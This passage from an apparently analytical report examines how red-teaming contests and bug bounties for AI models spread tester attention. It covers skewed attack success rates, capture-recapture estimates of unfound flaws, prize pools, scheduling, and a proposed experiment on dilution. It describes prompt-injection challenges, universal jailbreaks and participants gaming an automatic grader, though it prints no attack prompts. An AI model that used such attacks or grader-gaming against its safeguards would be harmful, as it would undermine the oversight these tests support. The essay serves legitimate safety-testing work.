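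|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 9,000 | 95 | 0.95% |
| Model A, after half the expert attempts go elsewhere | 500 | 9,000 | 70 | 0.74% |
| Model B | 500 | 9,500 | 87 | 0.87% |

In the second row, model A seems to have become about a fifth more robust, although nobody changed it. Model B scores better than model A did with all its experts, even though both experts and novices find B easier to break. Organizers could correct this by calculating separate success rates for experts and novices, then weighting them by the same mix of the two groups for both models. If experts made a tenth of the attempts on model B, it would score 1.14 percent and correctly rank below A. Organizers would need some record of skill to do this, such as results in earlier contests.

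Too few attempts can also make a model look less safe. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model entered late and received few attempts. The participants who remained by then had presumably practiced for weeks and collected attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues considered whether uneven attention could explain why attack success rates differed between models in the injection challenge. They found no clear relationship between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it, and concluded that the differences reflect the models themselves. But most models had similar numbers of attackers, and 50 people made most of the attempts. If those 50 focused on some models more than others, the number of attackers per model would barely change.

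Their conclusion is still convincing for the largest gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5, while in the example above, even replacing every expert with a novice changes the rate only tenfold. But a modest difference in attackers' skill could have produced the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3 percent.

### Estimating what nobody found

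Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites a review of the method's use for fish and wildlife.

Suppose one group of testers finds 40 flaws in a system, and another group, working separately, finds 30. Twelve flaws are on both lists. The first group therefore found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 40 are 40 percent of the total:

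**estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

Together the groups found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. The estimate depends on the 12 duplicates, which a bounty program would normally regard as wasted work.

Spreading the testers over more targets reduces the number of flaws that both groups find. If each group becomes half as likely to find any given flaw, they will typically find 20 and 15 flaws, with three in common. The estimated total is still 100, but one more or one fewer in common would change it to 75 or 150. With 12 in common, the same change would move it only to 92 or 109. A thinly spread crowd may find more flaws overall but leave each company with a much less precise estimate of how many remain.

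The method assumes that the groups search independently, so that the second group is no more likely to find a flaw the first group found than one it missed. Shared tricks break this assumption. If both groups had read about the same attack and used it to find the same flaws, they might have 20 in common instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 60. Together they would have found 50 different flaws, so the company would think that ten remained when the real number was 50. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. Groups that specialize in different parts of the system have few findings in common, which makes the estimate too high.

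*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, counts a duplicate as an independent rediscovery when a different bug hunter submitted it. This reasonably excludes people who report the same flaw twice, but two people who use the same tool or read the same advice aren't independent in the sense the estimate requires.

Red teamers probably violate the assumption more often than bug hunters do, because one template can break many models. In the injection challenge, nine people contributed to one family of nearly identical attacks that opened with harmless content. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same published techniques. A capture-recapture estimate of an AI model's flaws would therefore tend to be too low, making the model look safer than it is.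 Organizers would also need to decide whether a "flaw" is a wording, a strategy or a broken scenario before they could count matches.

### How organizers even out the attention

The organizers of the injection challenge shuffled the made-up model names for each participant, listed the models alphabetically by those names, and selected the first one by default. This made the default effectively random, so people who never changed it wouldn't all attack the same model. It prevented favoritism at the start, but participants could still abandon a model once they found it hard to break.

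Organizers also give every model the same tasks, because a model that people attacked mainly in easy scenarios would otherwise look worse than one they attacked in hard ones. In the injection challenge, attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents using ordinary tools and 2.5 percent against coding agents. However, three models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested in the scenarios where an agent operates a computer screen. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often in those scenarios, at 16.2 percent. Dziemian and colleagues note that if those scenarios were excluded, it would still rank as the easiest model to break, but by a much smaller margin.

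The strongest safeguard is to rerun successful attacks on every model, including those that received little attention. In the injection challenge, this changed the ranking. Gemini was by far the easiest model to break during the contest, but in the reruns, attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53 percent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 percent) than against Gemini (45 percent). Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust.

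*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used 4,700 attacks from the agent challenge in a similar way and reported what share of forbidden behaviors each model showed after a fixed number of attacks. Models showed between 20 and 60 percent of the behaviors after one attack, and most showed close to 100 percent after ten. Comparing models after the same number of attacks controls for the amount of testing, but not for which attacks people chose to try.

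That choice can favor a neglected model. Organizers can rerun only the attacks that people have found, and people find a model's particular weaknesses by working on that model. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the injection set came from successful attacks on Opus. Attacks that break weaker models seldom work on robust ones, so a robust model that few experts attacked would do well in the contest and probably in the reruns too.

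Automated attackers can make the same number of attempts on every model. Gray Swan's Shade, an AI system trained to attack other models, made up to 200 attempts per scenario on Reflection's Beam model. Reflection reports that attempts in areas such as cyberattacks rarely worked, but Shade eventually succeeded in most of those scenarios. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate and still be likely to fail against a persistent attacker. Giving each model the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee that the test is equally hard for all of them. Reflection cautions against comparing models on the injection test because its attacker had trained against Claude models.

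### Which companies report the effort?

Anthropic has published hours for several of its tests. The last column of this table applies the rule of three to them. For the demo, where one person found a universal jailbreak, the calculation uses 4.7 instead of 3:

| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,570 hours |
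| Public demo, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Everyday version, reported January 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty, reported June 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

The figures for Fable 5 come from SC Media, which adds that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks. The defenses probably improved over this period, but the results became weaker guarantees because people spent fewer hours on the tests. A system as easy to break as the one in the demo would have had a 76 percent chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing. The tests also used different questions and definitions, so the table compares the strength of the evidence rather than the models themselves.

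Besides the bounty participants, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's internal teams and other outside testers attacked Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken them. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

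Sharma and colleagues give the fullest account of who took part in a test. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants for their available time, experience and ethical judgment, and counted someone as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers. The participants ranged from professional red teamers to motivated newcomers. The researchers estimated the hours spent from usage logs and adjusted them using self-reports, which gave a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They acknowledge that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

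Even this careful estimate doesn't measure skilled attention, because it counts a newcomer's hour the same as an expert's. Some of those hours went into beating the automatic grader rather than the defense. In the best-scoring reports, participants often reworded a dangerous question as a harmless one or produced very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist. They also earned the bounty for answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack after that.

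Reflection also publishes hours. Outside red-teamers spent 1,500 hours on Beam, but they covered 13 categories of harm, an average of about 115 hours each. They spent some of that time on earlier versions, so the released model received fewer hours. Reflection's own staff made more than 2,000 attempts in 96 hours. Neither total shows how much expert time went into a particular danger, such as biological weapons.

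Records of testing effort may soon also affect how companies rate jailbreaks. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower score for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work. But a jailbreak might go undiscovered for months because few specialists were looking. To judge whether it was hard to find, a company needs to know how many hours skilled people spent searching.

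### Real attackers choose their targets too

One could reply that uneven attention is realistic. Criminals also prefer easy targets and give up on hard ones, so they may ignore the same models that red teamers ignore.

Red teamers choose targets for points and prizes, or because something new looks interesting, while thieves choose them for money. If a popular assistant can read millions of people's email, a thief may spend months on it even if other models are easier to break, because breaking an assistant that nobody uses would earn nothing. Red-teaming challenges deliberately hide the model names that would reveal which targets are valuable. CAISI notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defenses.

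The reply has some merit if the aim is to predict how many attacks will succeed in the real world, since that depends on how often people attack a model as well as how easily it breaks. But it is better to estimate the two separately, because a model's popularity can change within months of its release, and a contest score that already included one crowd's preferences would be hard to adjust.

Contests can also overstate the danger, because organizers give red teamers information that real attackers would have to discover. In Anthropic's demo, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. These advantages make all the models in a contest look weaker than they would be in use, but a comparison between two models is still biased if experts spent 300 hours on one and 30 on the other.

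## How should organizers schedule and pay for several challenges at once?

If experts spend 300 hours on one model and 30 on another, organizers can only partly correct the scores afterward. It is better to use dates, entry rules and prizes to influence how experts divide their time from the start. Organizers have tried many arrangements but rarely compared them, so most arrangements are supported by plausible arguments rather than tests.

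### Together or in turn?

Suppose an expert has 20 hours a week, and each of two challenges contains a weakness that takes 30 hours to find. If both challenges run in the same two weeks and the expert divides the time evenly, they find neither weakness. They would find both if the challenges ran one after the other for two weeks each, or together for four weeks. An organizer who can't avoid an overlap can therefore make up for it with a later deadline. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2024) includes a similar rule, under which the company could extend its email contest if fewer than four teams had solved at least a tenth of the levels by the closing date.

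Running challenges one after another makes models harder to compare. Red teamers who attack one model in May bring better attacks to the next one in June, so the June model looks weaker than it is. Organizers who want to compare models should have the same crowd attack them in the same weeks, but they can run contests on unrelated subjects one at a time. They also shouldn't wait for a free slot to test a model that a company is about to release.

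Contests that must overlap should probably require different skills, since Google's reward increase didn't seem to hurt its programs for other kinds of software. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty alongside its security bounty, and it accepts reports of problems that wouldn't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The two programs therefore overlap less in what they pay for, though some people may still divide their time between them.

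In June 2025, Gray Swan ran timed contests one after another while keeping open a long-running contest on single-message attacks, which had $4,000 of its $42,000 still unclaimed. A contest that stays open gives people something to do between events. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published whether people stopped working on the long-running contest whenever a timed one began.

### Releasing tasks in waves

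Adding new tasks each week brings people back and gives latecomers a fresh start, but it also draws attention away from older tasks and leaves less time for the last ones. Gray Swan's agent challenge lasted 30 days and added tasks every Saturday, so red teamers had 30 days for the first wave and only nine for the last. If no one had broken a task in the last wave, it might have been because time ran out. Organizers could avoid this by keeping every task open for the same number of days, even if that means closing them in stages.

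Waves suit tasks better than models, because a late arrival's score is hard to compare with the others, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

A small trial wave is easier to recommend. Dziemian and colleagues began the injection challenge with four scenarios and left them out of the reported results. DARPA, a US defense research agency, made similar use of the semifinal in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built automated systems to find and repair software flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that the semifinal exposed two problems with the design, which the organizers corrected for the final. One had disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding later waves produces more findings in total than releasing everything on the first day.

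### One prize pool or one for each target?

Suppose a contest offers $10,000 for breaks of two models, and red teamers break the weak one 950 times and the strong one 50 times:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 950 | 50 |
| Pay per break from one $10,000 pool | $10 | $10 |
| Pay per break from a $5,000 pool for each model | $5.26 | $100 |

With one pool, an hour on the weak model pays far more, because breaks come faster there. Separate pools remove that advantage. If everyone working on a model finds breaks at the same rate, then:

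**pay per hour = breaks per hour × pool ÷ (breaks per hour × total hours) = pool ÷ total hours**

If people move to wherever an hour pays most, two equal prize pools should attract equal hours whatever the models' difficulty, and doubling one pool should double the hours on that model. Organizers could use larger pools to direct attention to robust models without guessing how difficult they are.

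The calculation assumes that people don't mind risk. When a model breaks only once or twice in a contest, its pool goes to one or two people and everybody else earns nothing, which would keep many people away. The calculation also assumes that people can keep adding breaks, but the agent challenge counted only one per person for each model and behavior. A shared pool is simpler and works well for collecting many different attacks on ordinary models, while separate pools suit the search for rare breaks in strong ones.

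Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* divided its prize pool by date instead of by model. It set aside $15,000 for breaks across the first two waves and another $15,000 for each of the last two. This roughly doubled the money available per week in the second half, when people might have been losing interest. Winnings below the $100 payout threshold carried over to future competitions, which gave people with small winnings a reason to return.

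Theory gives little help with the choice. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) works out the best prizes for simultaneous contests, but assumes that each contestant enters only one. *Competition among Parallel Contests* (2022) notes that most of the literature makes the same assumption.

### Assigning people or letting them choose

Letting participants choose their targets suits a search for unusual flaws. People usually know what they are good at, and someone who enjoys attacking coding agents may give up if an organizer assigns them a shopping assistant. But free choice leaves some targets with few experts, so a comparison of models partly measures which models the experts preferred to attack.

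Organizers could combine random assignment with free choice. Everyone might spend their first two hours on a model that the platform picks at random, then choose their own targets. With the 464 participants and 13 models of the injection challenge, each model would get about 36 people and 71 hours of comparable testing. Because 50 people did most of the work in that contest, the platform should group participants by past results before assigning them, so that each model gets about four of the strongest. Organizers would compare models using results from the assigned hours and use the remaining hours to find as many weaknesses as possible. Topcoder has assigned contestants to contests at random, so the method is practical, but nobody seems to have tried it in a public red-teaming contest.

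Bounty platforms invite researchers to programs that suit them. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes this matching and credits platforms with making bounties viable for companies that couldn't attract enough attention alone. The benefit to small companies is plausible, since a researcher is more likely to notice an invitation than an unfamiliar company's website. But a platform also has a commercial reason to send its best researchers to its largest customers. A platform could test whether matching increases the number of distinct findings by sending some invitations at random and comparing the results. None appears to have published such a test.

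### Open entry or invited experts?

A separate expert track lets organizers set harder tasks and allow more time. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a security contest with 16 tasks over ten days in its standard track and 50 tasks over three months in its expert track, which gave experts roughly three times as many days per task. DARPA's contest narrowed 42 teams to seven finalists, few enough that the organizers could give each one its own budget and more freedom in how it ran its system.

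GitHub (2026) offers members of its invitation-only program higher pay, faster replies and closer contact with its security engineers. Faster replies may be a cheap way to keep good researchers, because bug hunters strongly dislike waiting. Researchers can qualify for the program with two high-severity findings or four medium-severity ones in the public program.

An invited track also suits dangerous subjects. Testers must apply to join OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI offers $25,000 to the first person to get past all five of its safety questions with one prompt, and may give smaller awards for partial success. If only complete success earned a prize, people would have little reason to report a promising but incomplete attack.

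The main argument against closed entry is that organizers can't always recognize talent in advance. They probably wouldn't have invited the lawyer who topped the original Arena, and when Bugcrowd's private programs opened to everyone, newcomers, most of them less experienced, found additional distinct flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* similarly argues that researchers complement one another, so programs should seek a diverse crowd rather than just a few proven people. Some evidence therefore supports inviting experts to a bounty program first and opening it to everyone later, though most of the gain from opening was brief.

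In red-teaming, an expert track can distort the results of a public contest run alongside it. Kahn reports that the redesigned Arena gives top performers a route into paid testing of real systems. This benefits them and may produce better private tests, but if they leave the public contest, the models there will seem to have become safer. Gray Swan's beginner track is less likely to have this effect, because its weekly tasks award the same ten points for every break and are unlikely to occupy an expert for long.

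### Paying for hours as well as finds

Suppose an expert breaks a robust model about once in 100 hours, and a contest pays $5,000 for each break. The average pay is $50 an hour, but someone who works for 20 hours has an 82 percent chance of earning nothing. Few people who depend on the income would accept that. Paying $25 an hour plus $2,500 per break costs the same on average, about $15,000 for 300 hours and three breaks. It also guarantees the 20-hour tester at least $500.

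The organizer then takes on some of the risk. If the testers find nothing in 300 hours, the organizer still owes them $7,500. In return, it knows how much skilled work went into the search, which a prize-only contest can't guarantee. Hourly pay therefore suits tests meant to measure a model's safety, and prizes alone are enough for finding flaws that turn up quickly.

Current prizes don't provide much of a living. By June 2025, the most successful person on the Arena had won $10,870 in about nine months of contests. The professionals in the university network test each earned nearly a fifth of that for as little as ten hours' work.

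Hourly pay may also attract people who expect to find little, and some might leave a chat window open while doing something else. Organizers can reduce both problems by capping the hours and inviting people who have succeeded at difficult attacks before. Google's grants drew top researchers away from their regular bounty work, which is some evidence that paying in advance attracts experts. But the study of those grants didn't report how many more flaws they produced. Reflection's purchase of 1,500 hours shows only that companies are willing to buy time.

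Companies can also recruit testers from outside the contest crowd. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test its defenses alongside its staff. If these researchers don't normally take part in bounties, the partnership adds skilled attention without taking it from another program.

### Loyalty tiers and bonuses for neglected targets

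In November 2026, OpenAI changed its bug bounty to compete for researchers in several ways. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base maximum for an exceptional finding is still $100,000, up from $20,000 before the 2025 increase announced in OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. Bonuses for report quality and loyalty can now bring the total above that maximum.

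The quality bonus rewards reports that help engineers reproduce and repair a flaw, such as those with a reliable demonstration. It suits a program that has plenty of reports but too few people to check them. The five loyalty tiers pay larger bonuses at higher levels. They give researchers who know OpenAI's software a reason not to try another company's program, and may encourage the long study that hard flaws require. But OpenAI will also pay loyalty bonuses to people who would have stayed anyway, and other companies may respond by adding tiers. The changes are a month old, and OpenAI has not reported any results.

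OpenAI's short campaigns will have separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features. That makes sense if new features are risky and OpenAI wants flaws found quickly. It seems less useful as a remedy for neglect, because researchers already hurry to new software for the easy bugs. The old features they leave behind need the bonus more. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that an earlier OpenAI promotion, which ran from March 26 to April 30, 2025, focused more narrowly on flaws in access control, the rules for who may see or change what.

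Google's reward increase is the best evidence that extra money can redirect attention, though partly at the expense of its ordinary applications.

Microsoft's email contest gave an automatic bonus by awarding more points for harder levels. A scoring rule like this directs people to tasks that few others have solved, whether hard or neglected. An organizer who records how long experts work on each target could instead add money to any target that has had less than, say, 50 hours of expert work by the middle of the contest.

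If red teamers expect such a bonus, some may keep a break secret until the payment rises. The organizer can prevent this by paying the bonus on earlier breaks of the same target too. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November, it similarly applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

### Who gains and who loses?

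When one sponsor raises its rewards, other programs may lose reports. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programs received fewer reports when new programs offered higher rewards, though this result has the same weaknesses as their main estimate, which concerns the number of launches. HackerOne's program managers believe the best researchers respond most to pay. If they are right, a small company that can't match $30,000 for a critical flaw may lose its few most important reports even if it keeps most of the others.

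Small companies can compete in other ways, such as replying quickly, widening the scope, or inviting people who already know their kind of software. They can also share a contest with larger companies, as Reflection did by co-sponsoring IPI Black. If each model's pool were proportional to its sponsor's contribution, the largest sponsor would get the most attention. Equal, jointly funded pools would protect smaller sponsors, though a company paying most of the cost might reasonably object.

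Participants mostly benefit from more offers, because organizers have to compete for them with higher pay, faster replies or more interesting work. But the benefits are uneven. By June 2025, fifteen people had won about $109,000 (31 percent) of the roughly $350,000 that Gray Swan listed as awarded. If a new contest has the same prize structure, most of the money will probably go to people like them, while most entrants still earn nothing.

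The public also needs every widely used model to get enough testing, an interest that none of these parties fully shares. A sponsor may be satisfied once its own model has been tested enough, even if it outbid the developer of another such model for the experts.

### An experiment that would measure dilution

A platform with a steady crowd could measure dilution by randomizing the weeks in which a second challenge opens. Simply adding a challenge would change two things at once, because the second one brings new targets and new money. The experiment therefore needs three kinds of week:

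- one challenge with $5,000 in prizes
- one challenge with $10,000 in prizes
- two challenges with $5,000 each

In every block of three weeks, the platform would use each kind once, in random order, and announce the choice only when the week begins. It would write sets of new tasks of similar difficulty and assign them to weeks at random, so that the effect of easier tasks wouldn't be mistaken for more attention. Each set should contain more tasks than the crowd can finish. The tasks in a two-challenge week should also be different enough to count as two challenges. Otherwise, the platform would only be measuring the effect of lengthening one.

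Before the experiment, the platform would group people by skill, based on their results in past contests. During the experiment, it would log each person's active time on each target and ask a sample of them how long they spent preparing attacks elsewhere. It could count each pairing of model and task that somebody broke as one distinct finding. Reviewers could also count distinct strategies, without knowing which kind of week each attack came from.

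The results might look like this, with invented averages of distinct findings per week:

| Outcome | One challenge, $5,000 | One challenge, $10,000 | Two challenges, findings at the first | Two challenges, findings at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of dilution | 20 | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| Per-target dilution only | 20 | 24 | 14 | 28 |
| Per-target and total dilution | 20 | 24 | 9 | 18 |

The test for per-target dilution compares the first and third columns of numbers, because the individual challenge has the same prize in both. In the second row, findings for that challenge fall from 20 to 14. The test for total dilution compares the second and fourth columns, which have the same total prize money. In the last row, the crowd finds 18 weaknesses across two challenges but would have found 24 in one.

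The platform should repeat both comparisons for each skill group. Total findings at the first challenge might stay at 20 while experts' hours there fall from 200 to 120, because beginners make up the difference with easy breaks. A platform that looked only at the total would miss this loss of skilled attention. If experts' hours stayed the same but their findings fell, the platform would have to look for another cause, such as fatigue.

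### What could go wrong with it

The biggest problem is the small number of events. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the platform needs about:

**weeks of each kind = 2 × (2.8 × week-to-week variation ÷ drop to detect)²**

If findings typically vary by 30 percent from week to week and the true drop is 25 percent, the platform needs 23 weeks of each kind, or 69 in total. With 15 percent variation, it needs only six of each. Hard breaks are the most difficult to study. If experts produce five a week, chance alone makes the count vary by about 45 percent, and detecting a 25 percent drop would take about 50 weeks of each kind. Experts' hours should vary less than their breaks, so hours are the better main measure. Several platforms could run the same design and combine their results.

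Randomizing people would produce an answer sooner. The platform could invite half of each skill group to the second challenge and compare their hours at the first with those of the other half. But invited people would tell their friends about the new challenge or pass on attacks that work, which would weaken the comparison. Gray Swan forbids sharing attacks during an event, but it can't see every private conversation. Randomizing weeks avoids leaks between the two groups, but people who learn a trick in one week can still use it in the next. The random order helps balance this out, and a few days' break between weeks would reduce fatigue.

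People's work on other platforms is harder to observe. A four-week outside contest like the one in CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could draw people away during the experiment, and in a short experiment it might affect one kind of week more than another. Keeping each block to three weeks limits this problem. A second challenge might also draw its experts from a rival platform, in which case the experiment would show no dilution even though the rival had lost them. Wachs found that more active HackerOne researchers were more likely to link to their profiles on other sites, so with their permission a platform could track some of the most important people elsewhere. It would have to ask the rest how many hours they worked on other contests that week.

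OpenAI may be able to use its existing logs for a rough first look at whether simultaneous bounties dilute attention. Under OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), accepted testers could attack both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until July 27, 2026, for up to $50,000 each, and only GPT-5.6 after that. If the same testers spent more time on GPT-5.6 after that date, that would suggest the two models had been competing for their attention. This would be weaker evidence than a proper experiment, because the date wasn't random and testers may have been losing interest by then.
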